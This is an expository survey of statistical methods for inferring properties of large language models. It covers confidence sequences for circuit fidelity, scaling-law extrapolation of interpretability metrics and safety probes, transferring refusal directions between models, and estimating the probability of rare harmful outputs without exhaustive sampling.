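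The exact measurements must come from the model and the inputs that the claim is about. Suppose that 80% of a company's conversations are short, with an average error of 0.1, and 20% are long, with an average error of 1.0. The overall average error is 0.28. If the company measures only short conversations, it will correct its estimate by 0.1 and still be off by 0.18, which is five times the standard error of 0.036. Measuring more short conversations would make the result look more precise but not more accurate. Exact values from toy models have the same problem.

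With a random sample from the frontier model, researchers can measure the sum of toy error and shift error, so they no longer have to estimate the two separately. Such a sample would also make the conformal intervals from the section on learned predictors valid. The only remaining error is mismatch, which is the difference between the quantity researchers measure and the property they care about.

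### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often look at their results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Someone who keeps checking will eventually see a favourable interval by chance.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this problem with *confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence has one interval for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true average, so researchers can stop sampling whenever they like. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the difference between two prompts' outputs that a patch restores.

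The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible sample sizes. Size *n* receives δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval at size *n* is the sample average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*).

With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 measurements, the interval is ±0.070. A comparable interval for a fixed sample size would be ±0.030, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

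A second version is usually much narrower because it takes account of how little the scores vary. For every possible average *m*, it simulates a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below *m*. Each bet multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(score − *m*),

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier scores. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore excludes every *m* for which it has reached 20.

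Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97% of the difference on average. The betting version needed 102 measurements to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and the simple version needed 1,875. For a threshold of 95%, the betting version needed 357 measurements, while the simple version had not succeeded after 2,000. A separate test simulated 500 evaluations and checked the result after every ten measurements. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

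The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the target population, and researchers devote 30% of their measurements to it and draw the other 70% from the whole population as usual. It makes up 30.7% of the sample, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.307 ≈ 0.033, and every other result gets a weight of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the average over the original population. In Asiaee's experiments, however, such targeting did not reduce the number of measurements needed. For one compressed image classifier, establishing high fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original network, took 131 measurements with targeting and 64 with ordinary random sampling. Random sampling needed slightly fewer measurements in the typical run even to show that another classifier's fidelity was low.

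Testing many circuits and reporting only the best one requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of circuits.

A certificate of this kind applies only to the stated inputs and interventions. One of Asiaee's compressed image classifiers matched the original network in 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image. When the chance was 50%, it matched in only 69%. Both numbers can be correct, and researchers cannot use a confidence sequence to determine which is relevant to their question.

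### Interactions between components

Even the exact effect of a single component depends on how researchers measure it. They can *remove* a head's information, by running the model on the original prompt and giving the head its activation from an altered prompt. Or they can *insert* it, by running the model on the altered prompt and giving the head its activation from the original. Write *Y*(*p*, *h*) for the output when the rest of the model reads prompt *p* and the head has its activation from prompt *h*. With *o* for the original prompt and *c* for the altered one, the two effects are

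removal = *Y*(*o*, *o*) − *Y*(*o*, *c*),
insertion = *Y*(*c*, *o*) − *Y*(*c*, *c*).

The difference between them, removal minus insertion, is the *interaction* between the head and the rest of the model.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of insertion and removal for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the two-name task. For one head that copies the right name to the output, insertion raised the score difference between the two names by 2.58, the most of any head. Removal lowered it by only 0.29, ranking the head 12th. Both measurements are exact, so correcting attribution patching towards either one would not resolve the disagreement between them.

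The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On agreement prompts that differ in a single word, the rankings by removal and insertion had a correlation of 0.996. With larger changes to the prompts in the two-name task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 networks compiled from programs, so a patching method can do well on such networks without accounting for interactions.

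Groups of heads also interact. Removing the 26 heads of the published two-name circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads with the circuit intact lowered it by 1.44. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 6.19 from removing all 144 heads, but the measured drop was only 3.68. Once the circuit is removed, the other 118 heads raise the wrong name's score relative to the right one, so removing them as well increases the difference by 1.08.

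Single-head patching would badly mislead the company with the password monitor. Removing one head leaves the other routes working, and inserting one has little effect because even the shortest route needs 19 heads. The company could measure 200 random heads exactly, get a narrow interval around an average effect near zero, and conclude that no head matters. To find the 60 heads involved, it would have to patch groups of heads, for example by disabling one route and checking which heads become important.

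### Circuits that fail on altered prompts

Exact measurements on one kind of prompt may also be a poor guide to another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in models with up to eight billion weights, then tested it on other versions of the same task. Of 136 pairs of versions, there were 43 in which each version's circuit worked on the other version, 86 in which only one of the two circuits did, and 7 in which neither did.

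One task gives a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what one of the boxes contains. Rai and colleagues scored each circuit on a scale where 1 means it performs as well as the full model and 0 means it performs the same as a model with every component patched. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

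Mixing different prompts in the sample can hide this kind of failure. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and almost all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A high score on a mixed dataset is therefore no evidence that the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

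Circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying repeated text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those specific to one frequency range also worked on the others. Even repeated searches on the same kind of prompt returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the tests told the rules apart.

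The two studies are compatible, because rare words may not require a different computation, while a different position in a list might. Both support testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt instead of comparing lists of connections. The company should likewise report its results separately for passwords that appear early and late in a conversation, and for those in plain text and in code. A circuit that restores 99% of the behaviour in nine-tenths of conversations but only 30% in the rest averages 92%, so it would pass a test that requires an average of 90%.

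## Inferring a large model's properties from other models

To correct an estimate with exact measurements, researchers must run and patch the large model itself. That is impossible for outsiders if the model is closed, and for everyone if it doesn't exist yet. In these cases, researchers have to infer the large model's properties from other models, either by extending a trend over several sizes or by studying one model as a stand-in.

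### Interpretability metrics extended to an 8B model

Trends in interpretability metrics rarely face a test at a larger size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, provide one with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights and a *concept module* between its last layer and its output. The module writes each activation as a sum of known concepts from a library of over 33,000 labelled ones, unknown concepts that the model forms during training, and a remainder. Four metrics describe how well this works:

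- *Concept loss* measures errors in detecting which known concepts a passage contains.
- *Independence loss* measures the statistical overlap between the known and unknown concepts.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of the output scores that comes from concepts instead of the remainder.
- *Concept alignment* is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its label.

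Madsen and colleagues trained small versions at four levels of compute, with four to six model sizes at each level. They fitted every metric *m* to the training compute *C* with the formula

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* *C*^(−β),

where *e* is the value that the metric approaches with unlimited compute. They also tried a formula with separate terms for the number of weights and the number of training tokens. Then they extended both to Steerling-8B.

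| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from weights and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

With the compute formula, three of the four predictions were close to the measured values. The exception was the independence loss, which was 1.55 against a predicted 2.16, so the model separated the two groups of concepts better than expected. The second formula had fitted this metric much better on the small models, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.75, but its prediction of 0.62 was too low and further off. A close fit to small models is therefore a poor reason to prefer one formula for extrapolation.

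The three successes are also less impressive than they look. The error in concept loss was below 0.0004, but the loss itself is only about 0.002, so the error could be up to a fifth of it. Concept contribution can't exceed 1 and alignment can't exceed 5, and a metric already close to its limit is easy to predict. A fair baseline would be to predict that the large model has the same value as the largest of the small models.

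Steerling-8B is a favourable case for extrapolation because every size has the same kind of concept module and the same library, so the metrics measure the same thing at each size. In an ordinary model, researchers first have to find the features or circuits, and these may differ between sizes, as they did in the three sibling models in the first section. Steerling's training also directly targets three of the four metrics, all but alignment, which makes a smooth trend more likely. The four metrics take little compute to measure at eight billion weights, unlike an exact circuit size.

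Two differences between the small models and Steerling-8B made the test harder. The concept module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B was also trained on a broader mixture of text. Either difference could have contributed to the inaccurate prediction of independence loss.

### Fixing the test before measuring

Someone who tries several formulas and sees the large model's value first can always report the formula that came closest. A held-out-size test prevents this:

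1. Choose the formula, and the largest error that the decision can bear.
2. Set aside the largest models for which exact values are available.
3. Fit the formula to the smaller models and write down the predictions.
4. Measure the held-out models and count how many predictions fall within the permitted error.
5. Compare this count with that of a simple null, such as a straight line through the last two sizes.
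6. Only then refit the formula to all the models and extend it to the frontier model.

The gap between the fitted and held-out models should match the gap between the held-out models and the frontier model as closely as possible. The same precautions apply to extrapolating from common events to rare ones, which the next section covers.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran such a test on ordinary language models. Their probes read a model's activations to detect false statements, harmful requests and similar problems. For false statements, the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. The decline roughly followed the power law *A* *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of weights. Wu and Wei fitted the law to at least three of the smallest models in a family and recorded a prediction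 before measuring the next size. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line in log *N* through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54%.

The law therefore does better than the null, but an error of 0.02 is more than a third of the 72-billion-parameter model's 0.056. The next size was also only about two to three times as large as the largest fitted model. The constants differ between families. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. After six doublings, the error would be 19% of its original value in Qwen3.5 and 65% in Ministral-3, so a developer who used another family's rate could be wrong by more than a factor of three.

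Some extrapolations have succeeded over much larger gaps. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the training loss of particle-physics models over 136 combinations of size and compute. It then predicted, to within 0.66%, the loss of five later models trained with up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. However, training loss is about the most favourable quantity to predict, because training minimises it. Training may not optimise an internal property, so success on loss is weak evidence that other quantities can be predicted as well. Similarly, the metanetworks that still worked at 42 times their training width did so under only one training rule.

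### Formulas that agree only near the data

A held-out test can fail to detect a wrong formula if the held-out models are too close to the others. Suppose a metric equals 1 for the smallest model and falls as the relative size *s* grows. Two candidate formulas are

*f*(*s*) = *s*^(−0.301) and *g*(*s*) = 0.05 + 0.95 *s*^(−0.34).

The first falls towards zero. The second has a floor of 0.05.

| Relative size | *f* | *g* | Difference |
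|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.069 | 0.038 |

With a measurement error of about 0.02, measurements at sizes 1, 10 and 100 can't distinguish the formulas, and neither can one on a held-out model of size 1,000, so both formulas would pass the test. At size 100,000, their predictions differ by more than a factor of two. If a company considers a model safe when the metric is below 0.05, *f* predicts that the largest model will qualify, while *g* predicts that no model ever will.

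Real training runs show the same problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the loss of language models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the fit at 268 million. Fits to independent samples of training runs agreed near the data but diverged far from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. In one comparison, the treatment of the floor determined whether it seemed better to normalise (rescale) a transformer's activations before or after each layer's computation. The fits suggested that normalising afterwards would eventually do better if each design had its own floor, but that normalising beforehand would stay ahead if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred normalising beforehand, partly because it did better at the sizes they had trained.

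The small models also have to be well trained. When the researchers tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no trend. With 256, the fit was accurate. A search that thorough is practical for models with a few million weights. If the property depends on training settings, a trend across carelessly trained small models may mostly reflect how badly each size was tuned.

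### When small models show no trend

Performance on particular tasks is harder to extrapolate than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved predictably as the training loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, where the set-up differed in the number of answer choices and other details. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. A reading task showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend emerged over a wider range.

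*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this variety as a major obstacle and replaces the fixed formula with a learned extrapolator. This avoids choosing between formulas like *f* and *g* by hand, but the learned extrapolator itself needs testing for distribution shift.

Small models often can't do a task at all, so their scores show no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve almost 100% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 12%. The two small models scored so close to zero that almost any steep curve would have fitted their scores.

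Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by giving the models part of a worked solution as a hint. Accuracy rises smoothly with the length of the hint, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. If showing half the solution raised accuracy as much as training with ten times the compute, a small model's score with that hint would predict the unaided score of a model trained with ten times the compute. The researchers fitted one formula to all model sizes and hint lengths, then set the hint length to zero to predict accuracy without a hint. With the same two Qwen2.5 models, this reduced the error from 88 percentage points to 3. Across all the model families and benchmarks they evaluated, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

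Repeated training runs reduced the error here too. On one series of models, a version of the method had an average error of 3.3 points when most sizes had several training runs, and 10.2 points when each size had only one. The method predicts accuracy, and extending it to internal mechanisms would need further evidence, because a small model that finishes a half-written solution may use different components from a large model that solves the whole problem.

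### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far an open model can stand in for a closed one, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main experiment used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded the *log-odds*, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This change, called the sentence's *attribution*, measures how strongly the answer depended on that sentence. Computing it requires only the answer probabilities, which some commercial services report.

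They measured agreement between two models by the squared correlation, *r*². The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds, 0.45 for the attributions, and 0.17 when they deleted single words. Measurement noise can't explain the low figures, since repeated measurements gave an *r*² of at least 0.91. Models often agreed on the answer while relying on different parts of the passage.

However, the comparison makes agreement on answers look better than it is. Suppose two models each have log-odds of +2 when the answer is yes and −2 otherwise, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The true answer contributes a variance of 4, so the correlation is 4/5 and *r*² is 0.64. But among the yes questions alone, the models don't agree at all on which answers are more certain. Attributions don't have this advantage, because taking the difference between the log-odds with and without a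 sentence cancels the true answer's contribution.

When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, most of the gap disappeared:

| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

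We therefore can't conclude that models' answers generally agree more than their attributions do. But even at the highest median for attributions, 0.56, one model's attributions leave almost half the variation in the other's unexplained.

Looking inside the open models could be misleading. Their attention patterns had a median agreement of 0.90, yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Splitting the attribution into factors shows where the disagreement arises. If deleting a sentence moves the final activation by Δ*z*, and *v* is the direction that separates yes from no, then

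change in log-odds = ‖Δ*z*‖ ‖*v*‖ cos(Δ*z*, *v*).

The models agreed well on the size of the move, ‖Δ*z*‖ (0.84), but poorly on its angle to *v* (0.20). A sentence that greatly changes one model's activations usually does the same to another's, but it may affect the answer differently.

Stand-in models are more reliable on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which it was a good stand-in. The test requires probabilities, so it could not be run on the Claude and GPT-5 families,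 whose services do not report them.

### Carrying directions between models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They studied eleven open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. One of their tools was the *refusal direction*, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They computed the direction in a source model and used a linear map to transfer it to a target model. They fitted the map by running both models on the same prompts and using regression to predict the target's activations from the source's.

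*Recovery* compares the effect of the carried direction with that of the target's own direction. It is 100% if the effects are the same and 0% if the carried direction has no effect. The researchers also carried a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness, and tested it on science questions (ARC) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
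|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the effect is specific to the carried direction. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough. Model size made little difference. When the map included task prompts, the direction from a model with one billion weights recovered 101% of the effect in a model with 70 billion.

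The prompts matter because a regression can't learn about directions in which its data never vary. In the simplest case, if the squared variation of the prompts along a direction adds up to *S*, the fitted map keeps a share

*S* / (*S* + λ)

of that direction, where λ is the regression's penalty on large coefficients. With λ = 1, the share is 99% for *S* = 99 and 1% for *S* = 0.01. School mathematics contains almost nothing that separates harmful from harmless requests, so a map fitted to it nearly erases the refusal direction.

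Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score between 0 and 1, which users can compute without labels from the target. Recovery averaged 99% for refusal directions that scored at least 0.95 and 4% for those that scored below 0.8. Few warnings about distribution shift track the actual error so closely. The score also helps explain earlier reports that maps between models fail on new subjects. Maps fitted to one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on eight other subjects.

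The method needs the target's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. A developer who has the activations may not need it, because the same 32 requests are enough to build the target's own refusal direction, with a recovery of 97%. Carrying a direction is more useful when labels are scarce. On ARC, the carried direction had a recovery of 88%, compared with −14% for the best direction the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations. The researchers left out targets whose own direction did not work, since recovery is undefined there. The results therefore show how well a direction carries over to models that have a similar one, but not whether a new model has one, which is harder to predict.

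### How far the two results agree

Chlenski and colleagues tested which inputs changed the answer, while Armstrong and colleagues tested what a direction does once it is active. The two studies are mostly compatible because they examine different steps of the computation. Suppose two models each collect evidence for "yes" along one direction, but the first takes most of it from the opening sentence of a passage and the second from the last. A suitable map can carry the direction from one model to the other and preserve its effect on the answer, but deleting sentences will still affect the two models differently.

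The results also differ in how closely a stand-in must match the target. A direction carried over from a stand-in has to reproduce an average, such as the share of harmless requests refused, and the map between the two models can use the target's activations on relevant prompts. An attribution has to be right for a particular sentence, and the only map is a change of scale.

They still disagree about how closely models correspond. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a well-covered direction carries over if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus random noise. Chlenski and colleagues note that if such a function were accurate and also matched the directions that separate the answers, attributions in the two models would be nearly proportional. The *r*² is only 0.45, or 0.17 for single words, so at least one of these conditions fails. One explanation is that the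 linear maps capture only about half the variation in the target's activations. That may be enough to preserve the average difference between two groups of prompts but too little to predict the effect of one sentence. It is unresolved whether the other half is harmless noise or computation that differs between the models.

Both groups used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so an experiment on the same pair could help settle this. Researchers could delete a sentence, use a well-covered map to translate the resulting change in activations from one model to the other, and compare the predicted change in the answer with the measured one. Accurate predictions would mean that the low agreement arose mainly from comparing the models without a map, while inaccurate ones would mean that models can share a direction but use it on different evidence.

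### Five kinds of correspondence

A claim that a finding "transfers" can mean several different things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between models:

- *Functional:* components in both models do the same job.
- *Developmental:* they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Positional:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
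- *Relational:* they interact with other components in the same way.
- *Configurational:* they occupy a similar region or arrangement in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers the functional kind the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the others additional evidence. Circuits can match in one way but not another. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using nine training runs of each. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all cases, and the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Their positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly, so even the timing would need a correction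 for size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the study does not confirm that they have the same function.

The refusal experiments support a functional claim and, in the regions that the map covers, a configurational one. They also provide some evidence about position. Half depth worked for nine of the ten targets, but in Qwen2.5-72B the model's own direction worked only at three-quarters depth. Anyone who assumed that the position carries over would have concluded that this model has no refusal direction. *Surrogate Fidelity* tests a more demanding functional claim, that two models respond to the same evidence in the same way, and finds only partial support for it.

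These results don't give an error rate for the next frontier model. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups build them for their own purposes. Success on 110 pairs of existing models is therefore weaker evidence about the new model than success on 110 random draws from a population that includes it.

The company with the password monitor should decide which kind of correspondence it needs between the frontier model and a stand-in before choosing the stand-in. It could use an open model to form the hypothesis that the frontier model has heads that copy earlier text, then check that functional claim with some patching. But the company still wouldn't know how many of those heads the frontier model has, even if the two models matched perfectly in function, because the number varied between training runs of Pythia-160m.

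## Estimating rare behaviour that sampling does not reach

The most direct way to measure how often a model misbehaves is to run it many times and count. Suppose the company with the password monitor tests its model on a million random conversations and sees no leaked password. If each conversation leaks with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true probability is below that. But at that rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 3,000 leaks.

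In general, *n* samples without an event give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. To show that it should expect less than one leak in a deployment of a billion conversations, the company would need three billion test conversations without a leak. Measuring the probability takes even more samples, because a standard error of 10% requires about 100 events, or 100 billion conversations if the probability is one in a billion.

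On toy models, researchers can often find out how frequently a rare behaviour occurs. If the inputs are strings of 20 opening or closing brackets, there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, and a small network can run on all of them. When there are too many inputs to list, researchers can run a small model billions of times. Neither method is practical for a frontier model.

### Small transformers with known answers

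In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each estimator had to predict how often a model would score a particular token highest as the next token after a random prompt. They used eight kinds of prompt, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, and drew each token in a prompt independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran every model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts of each kind. They then chose 256 tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed any given one of these events.

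The known answers are themselves uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is about 50% of the estimate. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, it is only 0.5%.

Two of the estimators use *importance sampling*. They draw prompts from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weight the results to match the original distribution, as Asiaee did when concentrating on suspected failures. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain word, and the word always triggers the event. If half of the prompts from the altered distribution contain the word, each prompt with the word gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 sampled prompts trigger the event, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error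 of about 3%. One estimator alters each position in the prompt separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can also find events that need a combination of tokens.

The other two estimators use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to calculate how often the gap would be zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final activation on each prompt into two pieces. It then combines every first piece with every second piece, so 65,536 activations could give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD's estimate is reliable only if the two pieces are independent.

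Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Altering positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is infeasible to reverse. No practical search would find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability immediately. They also note that their experiment is limited because real prompts don't consist of independent tokens and the behaviours that worry people usually take much more than one token.

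### How the scoring affects the ranking

For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, Wu and Hilton used the loss

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Many of the methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens.

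Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody could fit this adjustment on a deployed model. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also adapt *multilevel splitting*, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one activation in ten passes the first of nine thresholds, and one in ten of the remaining activations passes each later threshold, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the activations below the threshold and makes varied copies of the rest. It draws the variations from a fitted distribution of activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that fit is.

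When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A company that must not miss a dangerous behaviour might therefore choose a different estimator from a company with little time to investigate false alarms.

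### Estimating from structure

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which aims to replace sampling with calculations from a network's weights. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while measuring the catastrophe directly takes about 10¹⁸.

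The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three hold. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The phrase changes the frequency of each condition by only 0.1%, and three million random samples have a 0.3% chance of including an input that contains it. The samples can't establish independence, so the estimator has to derive it from the structure of the network.

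ARC doesn't expect people to understand this structure. An explanation could be as large as the network, and an algorithm would read it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for procedure: watch training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. This could work even if nobody has seen the model fail.

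### Cumulant propagation on wide random networks

ARC has started with untrained networks with random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this to the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights, and he expects it to be much harder.

The method, *cumulant propagation*, calculates a network's average output without running it on any input. *Cumulants* are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and all the higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

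1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a normal distribution.
2. Update them for multiplication by the layer's weights, which follows a simple exact rule.
3. Update them approximately for the ReLU units, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order *K*.
4. Repeat for each layer and report the mean of the output.

Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*y*)). The difference ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*y*) has mean 0 and variance 0.68. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.329, but the correct value is 0.282. Including the fourth cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. If the neuron instead sums 100 such independent differences, treating the sum as normal overestimates the average output by only about 0.05%, because sums of many independent parts are nearly normal.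 The method therefore works best on wide networks.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. The table compares the most efficient versions of their method with sampling at equal compute.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
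|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once *K* reaches 4 |

They also prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough permitted error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, which the experiments include. "Equal compute" here means an equal number of arithmetic operations. The current code does less well when measured by running time, because it spends most of its time on steps that account for few of those operations.

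One test of cumulant propagation on rare events used a network with four hidden layers, with the last ReLU replaced by a unit that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The same compute would be enough for 5,695 samples, which are almost useless for estimating probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it outperformed all the other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

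### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched to improve on these results for deeper networks. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a compute limit. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling.

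The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Methods could use at most about 1/15,000 of the compute that the organisers used for the reference values, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

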